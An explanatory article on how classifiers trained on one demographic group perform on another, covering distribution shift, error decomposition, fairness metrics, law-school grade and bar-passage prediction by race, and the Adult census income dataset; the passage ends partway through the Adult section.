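# Classifiers trained on one demographic group and used on another: law school, census income and credit

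## What can go wrong when a model learns from one group and judges another

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It uses facts about a person, such as a test score, an income or a history of late payments, to predict, for example, whether the person will pass an exam or repay a loan. An algorithm works out the rule for making these predictions from past records, each of which pairs a person's facts (the features) with what later happened to that person (the outcome). Most classifiers estimate the chance of the outcome as a score between 0 and 1, then compare that score with a cutoff. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the best cutoff is one half, provided the estimated chances are right.

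Those records often come mostly or wholly from one kind of person. A law school whose past students were nearly all white has records of how white students did. A bank has repayment histories only for the people it lent to. The training group, or group A, is the group whose records the classifier learned from. The unseen group, or group B, is a group that supplied no records but that somebody now uses the classifier on.

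A model trained without data from a group can still make good predictions about that group. For example, a rule learned from men about how income depends on schooling and hours worked might be accurate for women or badly wrong, and records about men cannot show which, however many there are.

### Why overall accuracy can look fine

A classifier's overall accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right, so each group counts in proportion to its size. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) uses π for the minority's share of the population. The overall error is then (1 − π) times the majority's error plus π times the minority's. When π is small, the minority's error can be very high and barely affect the overall error.

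In *How big data is unfair*, Hardt (2014) gives the example of a social network that tries to tell real user names from fake ones. Among white Americans, a unique name is a typical sign of a fake profile. In some ethnic groups names vary far more, and many real people have unique names. If the classifier has a 5% error rate, the errors could be noise that no classifier would eliminate. But if one user in ten has a minority name, the same rate could also mean that the classifier is right about every majority name and wrong about half of the minority names, which is no better than chance.

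A small drop in overall accuracy can also hide a large drop for some people. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. A two-point drop may not matter clinically, but if it falls entirely on a tenth of the patients, accuracy for those patients drops by 20 points.

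The obvious remedy is to compute accuracy for each group separately. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) reports two such measures: worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy for the group the model classifies least accurately, and accuracy disparity, which is the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups. Both require test cases from every group, but developers usually test a classifier on a random sample from the same set of records they used for training. If group B is missing from those records, it is also missing from the test, so the model can score very well even if it is inaccurate for group B.

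### How two groups can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard vocabulary for these shifts to differences between groups of people. Two of the cases it describes matter most here.

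Under **covariate shift**, some combinations of features are more common in one group than in the other, but people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. For instance, group B may have more people with low test scores, but a person with a given score is equally likely to pass in either group.

Under **relation shift**, the same features imply a different chance of the outcome in the two groups. Pfohl and colleagues call this outcome shift; others call it concept shift or Y|X shift. It usually happens because something that affects the outcome differs between the groups and is missing from the data. For example, two students may have identical scores, but one works nights to pay the rent. If night work is more common in group B and nobody recorded it, a score of 60 implies a different chance of the outcome in B than in the other group.

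A difference in base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is better understood as a result of other shifts than as a separate kind of shift. A group with more low scorers will have a lower pass rate even if people with the same score have the same chance of passing in every group, and a model with the right chance at each score will predict that lower rate correctly. A base-rate gap can also come from relation shift, or from both together, and you can't tell which from the size of the gap.

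In a special case called label shift, base rates differ between the groups, but people with the same outcome have the same mix of features in either group. Disease is the standard example. If flu produces the same symptoms in everybody but is more common in group B than in group A, a person with a cough is more likely to have flu in B than in A. A model trained on A would therefore tend to underestimate the chance of flu in B.

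Pfohl and colleagues show that under covariate shift alone, the best possible model for the whole population is also the best for each group, and adding group membership as an input gains nothing. Under relation shift, a model that ignores group membership has to compromise between the groups. These results assume an ideal model that gives the true probability for every combination of features. A real model trained on group A may have had only a handful of examples with the features typical of B, or may have fitted a straight line that is a good approximation in the range of features common in A but a poor one outside it. Covariate shift can therefore cause errors in practice, but more data or a more flexible model can fix them.

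### Splitting the gap in error

Write $r_g(x)$ for the expected error of a fixed model on people in group $g$ with features $x$, and $p_g(x)$ for the density of those features in the group, meaning how common they are. The group's overall error $R_g$ is the average of $r_g(x)$ over its own people. The gap between the groups then splits exactly in two:

$$R_B - R_A = \int r_A(x)\,\big(p_B(x) - p_A(x)\big)\,dx \;+\; \int \big(r_B(x) - r_A(x)\big)\,p_B(x)\,dx$$

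The one-line proof adds and subtracts the error the model would make if people in B kept their own features but had A's chances of the outcome, which is $\int r_A(x)\,p_B(x)\,dx$.

The integral on the left is the covariate term. It is positive when B has a larger share of the kinds of people the model often gets wrong even in group A. The integral on the right is the relation term. It measures how much more often the model is wrong about people in B than about people in A with identical features, averaged over the features of people in B. Singh and colleagues start from this split when they diagnose why a model has become worse in a new setting. Economists have used the same algebra on differences in average outcomes, such as wage gaps, since Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a version in 1973.

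The identity holds for any model and any pair of groups, so it is bookkeeping rather than an explanation. It also has some awkward properties.

Reweighting B's errors instead of A's is just as legitimate, but it changes the two terms, though not their sum. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show that this choice can reverse a conclusion. In one set of intensive-care patients, men died in hospital 3.5 percentage points more often than women. With women as the reference group, differences in condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of that gap. With men as the reference, the same differences appeared to lower men's mortality by 0.7 points, an estimate too noisy to distinguish from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets with linear regression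 and in 76 with a large pretrained model, though few of these changes were statistically significant (2 and 19 at the 5% level). They recommend reporting both directions, which seems right and takes little extra work.

A harder problem arises when the groups' features don't fully overlap. If nobody in group A has features $x$, then $r_A(x)$ has no definite value and can't be compared with group B's. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the relation term can then take any value. To deal with this, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the relation only among people whose features are reasonably common in both populations, and count the error on rarely seen people separately.

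One example is a model that predicts employment. It was trained on people in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, but its accuracy in Maryland was only 61%. The remedy depends on what causes most of the drop. If Maryland has more people of a kind that was already hard to predict in West Virginia, giving such people more weight in training may help. If Maryland has people of a kind that was rare in the training data, the developer needs a survey aimed at them. If the relation between the features and employment differs between the states, the developer needs a large amount of employment data from Maryland, or new features that make the two states comparable.

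Anyone with A's records and B's features can estimate the covariate term, at least where the two groups overlap. Estimating the relation term requires B's outcomes, which are missing when B is an unseen group.

### An example with small numbers

Suppose 100 people from each group take an entrance test, follow a course and then sit a final exam. All the numbers are invented.

| Entrance score | People in A | People in B | Chance of passing, same pass mark for both | Chance of passing in B, higher pass mark |
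|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| Middle | 20 | 50 | 70% | 30% |
| High | 60 | 20 | 90% | 90% |

A model trained on many people in A estimates the chances of passing as 10%, 70% and 90%. With a cutoff of 50%, it predicts that low scorers will fail and everyone else will pass.

When both groups have the same pass mark, the model is wrong about 14 people in group A (2 low scorers who pass, 6 middle scorers who fail and 6 high scorers who fail) and 20 in group B (3, 15 and 2 respectively). Its accuracy is therefore 86% for A and 80% for B. The whole six-point gap comes from the covariate term, because B has more people in the middle band, where the exam is hardest to predict for anyone. Leaving B out of the training data made no difference, since a model trained on B would have found the same three chances of passing, made the same predictions and got the same 20 people wrong.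 Somebody who saw only the two accuracy figures might wrongly blame the missing records.

Suppose B's examiners now raise their pass mark. This barely affects people who were far above or below the old mark, so we keep their chances of passing the same and lower the middle band's from 70% to 30%. The model still predicts that middle scorers in B will pass, and is now wrong about 35 of the 50. Its errors in B rise to 40. The covariate term is still 6 points, and the relation term is 50 people times 40 percentage points, or 20, which together give the gap of 26 between the two groups. A model trained on B would have predicted failure for the middle band and made 20 errors, so this time leaving B out of the training data lowers accuracy in B by 20 points.

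The model also overpredicts, meaning its average prediction for a group is higher than the group's average result. It predicts that 56 of the 100 people in B will pass, but only 36 do.

Here the relation term equals the increase in error from leaving B out, but in general they are different quantities. If the middle band's chance of passing in B falls only to 60%, the model makes 25 errors and the relation term is 5 points. A model trained on B would still predict a pass for the middle band and make the same 25 errors, so excluding B doesn't make the yes-or-no decisions worse. It does make the predicted chances too high, which matters if somebody uses the chance itself, for example to set an interest rate.

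The error can also go in the opposite direction. A blog post, *why might machine learning be unfair* (2016), describes an example from a lecture slide in which a minority repays its loans more reliably than the majority but has lower scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. The best single straight-line rule for the combined population denies loans to every member of the minority.

### Measures other than accuracy

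The same example shows how differently the common measures react to the same change.

| | Group A | Group B, same pass mark | Group B, higher pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who pass) | 70% | 56% | 36% |
| Average predicted chance | 70% | 56% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 80% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 39% | 58% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
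| Share predicted to pass | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Accuracy is hard to compare between groups whose base rates differ, because the base rate determines how accurate predictions can be without a model. With the same pass mark, predicting a pass for everybody would be right 70 times in group A and 56 times in group B. The model makes 16 more correct predictions than that in A and 24 more in B, although its accuracy is lower in B. With the higher pass mark, predicting failure for everybody in B would be right 64 times, which is better than the model's accuracy of 60%.

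The **false negative rate** is the share of people with the outcome whom the model wrongly predicted not to have it. In admissions or lending, these are people who would have succeeded but whom the model would turn away. The higher pass mark does harm mostly by raising this rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicted to have it.

**Calibration** means that among people given a predicted chance p of an outcome, a share p have that outcome. The model is calibrated for both groups under the common pass mark. Under the higher pass mark, it still predicts a 70% chance of passing for middle scorers in B, but 30% of them pass.

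**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) is the chance that a score ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the higher pass mark leaves low, middle and high scorers in the same order. It therefore falls only from 0.82 to 0.80 while accuracy drops by 20 points, so an analyst who looked at AUROC alone would see almost no change.

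Two further measures come from the fairness literature. **Demographic parity** holds when the model gives the same share of each group a positive prediction. **Equalized odds** holds when the false negative rate and the false positive rate are each the same across groups. Demographic parity does not depend on actual outcomes, so the last row of the table does not change with the pass mark.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, show that a fixed model that satisfied equalized odds will still satisfy it when base rates change, as long as people with the same outcome keep the same mix of features within each group. Demographic parity will generally break under the same conditions, because the share of positive predictions is an average of the true positive rate and the false positive rate, weighted by the base rate. Raising a pass mark violates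 the assumption that protects equalized odds, because the people who now fail include many middle scorers. The mix of features among B's failures therefore changes, and the false positive rate jumps.

Improving a classifier on one measure can make it worse on another. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) simulated a flu classifier for use at clinics that measured body temperature in different ways. Leaving temperature out of the model kept its accuracy steady from clinic to clinic but widened the gap in error rates between adults and children.

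To measure how much being left out harmed group B, one has to compare the model with another that did learn from B, and test both on B. These comparisons between groups don't measure that harm directly. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally when the groups differ, as it does in the example with a common pass mark.

### What a model can and cannot know about its own errors

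Even a good model's predictions are uncertain for some people, for two reasons. **Aleatoric uncertainty** remains however many records are collected, because people with the same features have different outcomes. Three in ten of the middle scorers in group A fail, and a million more records with the same features would not show which three. **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from having too few similar records, and collecting more would fix it. If group A had contained only two middle scorers, the estimate of 70% would be little better than a guess. Formulas based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

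High epistemic uncertainty should flag a person in B whose features rarely occurred in A, but it can miss errors caused by relation shift. With the higher pass mark, a middle scorer in B has the same features as thousands of middle scorers in A, so the model predicts 70% with low epistemic uncertainty, although the true probability is 30%.

A classifier's confidence does not reliably drop on unfamiliar cases. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) describes image classifiers that were trained to recognize a broad category from some of its subtypes and then tested on the others. They were overconfident on the unseen subtypes. Starting from a model already trained on a large image collection reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

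Finally, outcomes may be known only for people who were accepted. A bank does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a law school has no grades for the students it rejected. According to Pfohl and colleagues' analysis, this need not harm an ideal model if acceptance depended only on features that the model also has. It can if acceptance was linked to the outcome in some other way, for example because loan officers turned people down on well-founded hunches that were never recorded. The people they accepted would then be better risks than their features suggest, and a model trained on them would overpredict repayment for others with the same recorded features.

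## Law-school grades and bar passage predicted for Black, Hispanic and Asian students

In the 1960s, American colleges predicted students' grades from test scores, using equations based almost entirely on white students' records. Psychologists who studied admission tests did not yet know whether the predictions would hold for Black students at the same colleges. They were asking this kind of question decades before machine-learning researchers did.

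### Cleary's test of bias

Researchers still frame this question as Cleary (1966) did in *Test Bias*, a report on the SAT for Educational Testing Service. Later work usually cites the journal version, Cleary (1968). Cleary defined a test as biased for a group if the grades it predicts are consistently too high or too low for members of that group. A test on which Black students have lower average scores is therefore unbiased if they go on to earn correspondingly lower grades. Because predictions are compared with the grades students actually receive, this definition can't reveal unfair grading.

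The check is a regression. In the notation of Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Y is a student's grade average, X is the test score, e is the part the equation can't predict, and M is 1 for students in the minority group and 0 for white students:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 XM + e$$

The line for white students has intercept β₀ and slope β₁. The minority group's line has intercept β₀ + β₂ and slope β₁ + β₃. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, both groups have the same line. If β₃ is zero and β₂ is negative, the minority group's line is parallel to the white line but lower, so the white equation overpredicts for the minority group by the same amount at every score. Cleary's test therefore checks for relation shift but not covariate shift.

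Cleary had trouble finding Black students to study. Administrators overestimated how many they had, some colleges had too few to analyze, and most kept no record of race. At one college, two people separately identified Black students from the identification photographs in the files, and a third settled disagreements. Cleary then checked the result against a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organization. A second college, with about 10,000 full-time students, had 148 Black students.

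At two eastern colleges, the lines predicting grades for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At a third college, in the southwest, they did, and the predictions of Black students' grades were too high. The samples were small, so the two null results are weak evidence that the lines were the same.

According to Aguinis and Culpepper's review, most of the older studies found small differences in intercept and overprediction for Black students. Many people had expected underprediction. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, compared Black and white freshmen at 13 institutions and looked especially for cases where an equation suited to white students predicted too low for Black students.

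Psychologists still dispute that summary. Aguinis and colleagues ran a very large simulation in 2010 and concluded that Cleary's regression is itself biased, tending to miss real differences in slope and to find overprediction of minority groups where there may be none. In 2013 two College Board researchers, Mattern and Patterson, again found consistent overprediction for Black students, using records from more than 475,000 students. Aguinis and Culpepper reanalyzed those data by checking predictions on students who weren't used to fit the regression, and found differences in both intercept and slope. A 2020 meta-analysis concluded that ability tests often underpredict the job performance of Hispanic applicants, but other researchers have since disputed that conclusion.

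### Predicting first-year grades

Law schools have an unusually long record of this kind of research. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), a nonprofit corporation whose members are law schools, runs the LSAT admission test. According to LSAC's *LSAT Validity*, the council had carried out 128 studies for 97 schools by June 1968, when it voted to make the service permanent. Each school gets a report on how well LSAT scores and college grades predict its students' first-year average. Linn (1974) raised the question of bias in these predictions early on, in *Test Bias and the Prediction of Grades in Law School*.

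LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) gives the latest results. In the 2025 study, the average correlation with first-year grades was 0.42 for LSAT scores, 0.24 for college grades and 0.50 for the two combined. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The combined correlation ranged from 0.23 at one school to 0.71 at another. These correlations pool students of all races, so they can't show whether the predictions are too high or too low for any group.

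The main recent source on predicted law-school performance is LSAC's *Analysis of Differential Prediction of Law School Performance by Race/Ethnicity*, which covers students who entered 148 law schools from 2011 to 2014. Each school had enrolled at least 10 white first-year students and at least 10 who were Asian, Black or Hispanic. On average, the predictions were slightly too high for all three minority groups, and the error was smallest when the equation used both LSAT scores and college grades.

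LSAC concluded that the LSAT does not contribute to unfair admission decisions. That follows if unfairness means predicting too low, since a school that admitted strictly by the equation would give these applicants a small advantage. A forecast that is too high could still mislead an applicant deciding whether to borrow for three years of tuition. LSAC also cautioned that it had compared only averages, and that individual students in an overpredicted group may still do better than predicted.

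In its public summary, LSAC gives neither the size of the overprediction nor the equation it used to measure it, and the choice of equation affects the size. Suppose the lines for the two groups are parallel and the minority's is lower by $d$. An equation fitted to white students alone overpredicts the minority by exactly $d$. An equation fitted to everyone together, without race as an input, overpredicts it on average by

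$$d\,(1-\pi)(1-R^2)$$

where π is the minority's share of the students and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the test score accounts for. If the minority is 10% of the class and R² is 0.1, the pooled equation shows about four-fifths of the white equation's error. If the minority is 30% of the class and R² is 0.2, it shows little more than half. The pooled line has moved toward the minority's students, at the cost of predicting slightly too low for white ones.

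When a group has no records in the training data, the relevant equation is the one fitted to white students. Linn and Hastings (1984) examined equations of this kind in *Group differentiated prediction*, using data on Black and white students at 30 law schools. They wanted to explain why many earlier studies had reported that a majority group's equation overpredicts minority students' performance.

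### An imperfect score makes predictions too high

One explanation starts from the fact that a test score is a noisy measurement, and it works even if all the groups turn preparation into grades in the same way.

We can model a student's score as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is true preparation and $E$ is random error that averages zero in both groups. The reliability of the score, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from true preparation. We assume that grades depend on true preparation in the same way for everyone, $Y = \alpha + \beta T + e$. The groups' average scores are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, with $\mu_B$ lower.

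Nobody observes $T$, so the analyst fits grades to scores. In group A, a student who scores far below the average has probably had some bad luck, and the best estimate of that student's preparation is $\mu_A + \rho(X - \mu_A)$, which is closer to A's average than the score itself. The equation for A is therefore

$$\hat Y = \alpha + \beta\,[\mu_A + \rho\,(X - \mu_A)]$$

Applied to group B, its average prediction is $\alpha + \beta[\mu_A + \rho(\mu_B - \mu_A)]$. B's actual average is $\alpha + \beta\mu_B$. Subtracting one from the other gives

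$$\text{overprediction} = \beta\,(1-\rho)\,(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

On a scale where one point of preparation is worth one point of outcome, that is (1 − ρ) times the gap in means.

Suppose group A averages 160 on the test and a grade of 3.3, group B averages 150 on the test, each point of true preparation adds 0.05 to a student's grade, and ρ is 0.8. B's true average grade is then 3.3 − 10 × 0.05 = 2.8. Noise in the scores flattens the slope of the equation fitted to A to 0.04, so it predicts an average of 3.3 − 10 × 0.04 = 2.9 for B, which is 0.1 too high. Students in A who score 150 have an average true level of about 152. The equation predicts the same grade for students in B who score 150, but their true level averages about 150 because that is their group's mean.

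A more reliable test would reduce the overprediction, and so would a second predictor that measures some of the same preparation. This fits LSAC's finding that overprediction was smallest when the equation used both LSAT scores and college grades. It also fits Linn and Hastings's finding that the better the equation predicted white students' grades, the less it overpredicted Black students' grades. More records from group A would not reduce the overprediction, because the equation is already right for A.

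Random error in the test is probably too small to explain all of the overprediction. Good admission tests have reliabilities around 0.9, so random error would produce an overprediction of only a tenth of the grade gap that preparation causes. But a test measures some parts of preparation, such as legal writing or study habits, imprecisely or not at all. If the groups differ in those parts too, the effective ρ is lower and the overprediction is larger.

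### Who enrols, and what the equation leaves out

A second explanation concerns admissions. Law schools read letters of recommendation and personal statements, but LSAC (2025) explains that it can't include them in its validity studies because they are not numbers. Suppose a school rates the test score and the rest of the application out of 100 each, and admits white applicants with a total of at least 120 and Black applicants with a total of at least 100. If two admitted students each have a test rating of 50, the white student must have had at least 70 for the rest of the application, while the Black student may have had only 50. To the extent that these unrecorded strengths also help in law school, the white student will tend to earn better grades. The equation contains only the test score, so it predicts the same grade for both.

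Admissions decisions can strongly distort the relationship between LSAT scores and college grades. In LSAC's latest figures, the correlation between them is −0.05 among enrolled students, but LSAC estimates that it is 0.25 among applicants. The correlation is lower among enrolled students because those admitted with a weak score usually had strong grades to offset it, and those admitted with weak grades usually had a strong score.

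Linn and Hastings tested this explanation with a correction devised by the economist James Heckman. It estimates each person's chance of selection and adds a term based on that chance to the grade equation. The correction essentially eliminated the overprediction, which strongly supports selection as a cause. However, the procedure relies on assumptions about unrecorded factors, and its estimates can be sensitive to those assumptions.

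A third possibility is that race stands in for something else that the equation omits. Mbekeani and Koretz (2024), in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, studied students who graduated from New York City's public high schools in 2011 and went on to college. They note that earlier validity studies did not separate the characteristics of students from those of their schools. Black and Hispanic students may earn lower college grades than predicted partly because they attended high schools whose graduates of every race do so. If so, a developer could reduce the overprediction by adding information about schools, without using race.

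### What happens at law school

The predictions could also be wrong because of what happens after students enter law school, even if they correctly reflect what students bring with them. *Do Racial Preferences Affect Minority Learning in Law Schools?* (2013) reports that minority students were less likely than white students to graduate and to pass the bar exam required to practice law, even after adjusting for entering credentials. Clydesdale's *A Forked River Runs Through Law* attributes such gaps partly to law schools widening the differences that students arrive with, and points to stigma as one cause.

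The law professor Richard Sander has argued for a different mechanism, mismatch, in which students learn less when their classmates are much better prepared. In *Law-School "Mismatch" Is Worse Than We Thought*, an opinion article from the James G. Martin Center, Sander says that mismatch accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap in bar passage between Black and white graduates. He adds that race has no further effect once an analysis fully controls for mismatch, LSAT scores and college grades.

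The economists Rothstein and Yoon found no sign of mismatch in graduation or bar passage among Black students with moderate or strong entering credentials. The evidence they did find came from less-qualified Black students, many of whom no law school would have admitted without racial preferences. Those students have few counterparts outside the system of preferences, so a comparison can't isolate the effect of the school. Better statistics won't solve this problem of non-overlapping features.

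### The bar-passage data

Much of this argument draws on one dataset, which machine-learning researchers later adopted as a benchmark. The *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) followed students who entered American law schools in the fall of 1991. There were no reliable national figures at the time, and LSAC commissioned the study because of rumors that very few minority graduates were passing the bar.

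| Group | Examinees | Passed first time | Passed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,285 | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Asian American | 961 | 80.8% | 91.9% |
| Mexican American | 398 | 75.9% | 88.4% |
| Other Hispanic | 520 | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| Puerto Rican | 128 | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| American Indian | 107 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Black | 1,368 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| All, including other groups | 23,086 | 88.6% | 94.8% |

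Contrary to the rumors, most graduates in every group passed. These pass rates make accuracy on this dataset hard to interpret. A program that predicted "pass" for everyone would be right on 89% of first attempts, including 92% of those by white examinees and 61% of those by Black examinees. It would also satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, because it gives everyone the same prediction, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

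A real model with a cutoff of one half behaves much like that program. Wightman grouped similar schools into six clusters. In the cluster with the most white examinees, 57% of white graduates with law-school grades about two standard deviations below average passed the bar on their first attempt. A classifier trained on white graduates would therefore predict failure only for people with grades near the bottom.

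The same program can appear more or less unfair depending on how "pass" is defined. If it means eventually passing the bar, the accuracy of the program that always predicts a pass rises to 95%, and the gap in accuracy between white and Black examinees shrinks from 31 points to 19.

### How much of the gap is relation shift

Wightman reported separate pass rates for people with above-average and below-average LSAT scores, which is enough to split the gap in error into its two terms. The program that always predicts a pass is wrong about everyone who fails.

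| | White: share of examinees | White: failed first time | Black: share of examinees | Black: failed first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the LSAT average | 59% | 4.6% | 12% | 11.8% |
| Below the LSAT average | 41% | 13.0% | 88% | 42.4% |

If Black examinees in each LSAT band had failed at the white rate for that band, 12.0% would have failed. The white failure rate was 8.1%, so the covariate term, the part of the gap due to different LSAT bands, is 3.9 points. The actual Black failure rate was 38.6%, which leaves 26.6 points for the relation term, the part due to different failure rates within the same band. On these figures, about 87% of the gap looks like relation shift.

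Most of that is an artifact of using two broad bands. Among examinees below the average, white examinees had a mean LSAT score of 32.9 on the 10-to-48 scale then in use, while the means of the other groups ranged from 29.3 to 31. The bands also leave out law-school grades, which predicted bar passage better than anything else in the study.

Wightman fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to exact LSAT scores and law-school grades, then added race. The fit improved by a small but statistically significant amount. For people with the same LSAT score and the same grades, the odds of passing first time, relative to white examinees, were:

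- 0.76 for Black examinees
- 0.67 for Asian American examinees
- 0.65 for Hispanic examinees other than Mexican Americans and Puerto Ricans
- 0.88 for Mexican American examinees, which was not distinguishable from 1

The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Without any adjustment, Black examinees' odds were 0.14 times those of white examinees. With the adjusted figure of 0.76, a Black examinee has about an 87% chance of passing if a white examinee with the same record has a 90% chance, and about a 64% chance if the white examinee has a 70% chance. A model that ignored race would moderately overestimate minority examinees' chances, most of all for those whose chance of passing is near the middle of the range.

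Wightman also tested whether LSAT scores and grades mattered more for some groups than for others, which is the slope comparison in Cleary's test, and found no significant differences. Adding race did not noticeably improve the model's AUROC of about 0.87. As in the example with the higher pass mark, relation shift affects the predicted chances much more than the ranking.

Some of the shift comes from geography. Compared with examinees in the Northeast who had the same LSAT score and grades, those in the Far West had 0.55 times the odds of passing, and those in the Great Lakes states had twice the odds. 11% of white examinees took their first exam in the Far West, compared with 37% of Asian Americans and 34% of Mexican Americans. In a model without region, part of the regional difference therefore appears as a racial difference. When Wightman included region, race still improved the fit,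 but the chi-square statistic for the improvement fell from 28.2 to 16.7.

These results need a large qualification because the model uses law-school grades as a feature. Grades are not available when a school decides whom to admit, and they are themselves an outcome. Black graduates' grades, adjusted for differences between schools, averaged 1.2 standard deviations below white graduates'. If stigma or poor teaching lowered those grades, the harm appears in the model as a difference in features, and the relation between features and outcomes looks almost the same across groups.

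All of these regressions were fitted to data that included every group. Wightman also refitted one model, which used LSAT scores, grades and law-school cluster, on white examinees alone. The results were essentially the same as for everyone, mainly because white examinees made up 84% of the data. She did not use the white-only model to make predictions for other examinees, but later researchers have trained on the white records alone to test whether uncertainty scores flag errors for other groups.

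A 1997 article by Wightman compared minority law students whom schools would have rejected based on test scores and grades alone with those whom schools would still have admitted. The two groups' graduation and bar passage rates did not differ significantly. Even if a model somewhat overpredicts a group's performance, its low predictions can be a poor reason to reject most of the people who receive them.

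### Weaknesses as a benchmark

The data are 35 years old. Since then, LSAC has replaced the LSAT's scoring scale, and college grades have bunched near the top, which LSAC says makes it hard to tell strong students apart. A model's accuracy on the class of 1991 is weak evidence of how it would perform on current applicants.

People also dropped out of the data at every stage. About 40,000 students entered law school in 1991. Of these, 29,234 returned the first questionnaire and 27,478 agreed to release their records. Of those who agreed, 24,814 graduated during the study, and Wightman obtained bar results for 23,103. Rejected applicants were not in the study, and students who left law school have no bar result. Black students were 6.8% of participants at entry and 5.9% of those with bar results, largely because they withdrew at a higher rate.

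Fourteen states declined to supply results. For 967 people, Wightman relied on published lists of successful candidates, which do not name those who failed. She estimated that at most 64 of these people had failed an earlier attempt, too few to matter for the totals.

To make grades comparable across schools, Wightman put each school's grades on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then raised or lowered all of a school's grades according to the performance predicted by its students' LSAT scores and college grades. The adjusted grades therefore partly reflect LSAT scores, so a classifier that uses both is not combining two independent measurements.

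Machine-learning researchers use several versions of the law school dataset. The versions differ in which students and features they keep, and in whether "pass" means passing the bar on the first attempt or on any attempt. Accuracy figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. The choice of outcome alone changes the Black pass rate by 16 percentage points.

### Overprediction and wrongful rejection together

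Models of college success seem to contradict the findings on law school. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on a national survey to predict which American students would earn a bachelor's degree. Among students who earned one, the models wrongly predicted failure for 12% of white and 6% of Asian students, compared with 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students. Among students who did not, they wrongly predicted success for 65% of white and 73% of Asian students, but only 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students. The training data included all four groups, so the disparity does not come from leaving a group out.

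An equation can predict too high for a group on average and still wrongly reject a larger share of its capable members than of another group's, which may look like underprediction. For example, suppose true preparation has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with an average of 0 in A and −1 in B, and the noisy test score has a reliability of 0.8. Suppose also that anyone with true preparation above 0 will succeed, and that the school admits anyone whose predicted preparation, using A's equation, is above 0.

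The equation overpredicts group B's average level, giving −0.8 when the truth is −1. The school admits 19% of B, although only 16% would succeed. Even so, it rejects 22% of the people in B who would have succeeded, compared with 15% in A. It admits 7% of the people in B who would have failed, compared with 15% in A.

This happens because most of group B's capable members are only slightly above the cutoff, since the group's numbers fall off above that point, and a small downward error is enough to push them below it. Group A has many people far above the cutoff, and the same error would not push them below it.

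## Census income: learning from men and predicting for women

Minority students are scarce in the law-school data because few of them enrolled. In Adult, the dataset that algorithmic fairness researchers have used most, women are the smaller group. They make up a third of the records and seldom have the outcome being predicted.

### The Adult dataset

The Adult dataset, often called UCI Adult because it is in a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, contains 48,842 records from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. The task is to use facts such as age, schooling, occupation, marital status and weekly hours of work to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used the dataset in *Retiring Adult* (2021). Researchers still use it. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026)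 reports an accuracy of 87.5% with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and 85.4% with logistic regression.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) reports that the records cover 32,650 men and 16,192 women. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) shows that white men make up about 60% of the total. About 32% of them earned more than $50,000, compared with 12% of white women. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives the share earning more than $50,000 as 30.4% for all men and 10.9% for all women, and as 25.4% for white people and 15.3% for everyone else.

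Many researchers first remove records with missing values, which leaves 45,222 records in the version that *SoftAdaClip* (2025) uses. In that version, about 31% of men and 11% of women are above the income threshold. A program that answers "no" for everyone is therefore correct for about 69% of men and 89% of women.

### Why accuracy looks better for women

Real models show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult, which has half as many women as men. The model was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, which implies about 81% for men. The higher accuracy for women is misleading, because a program that always answers "no" is already right about 89% of them. The model improves on that program by less than 4 points for women and by nearly 12 for men.

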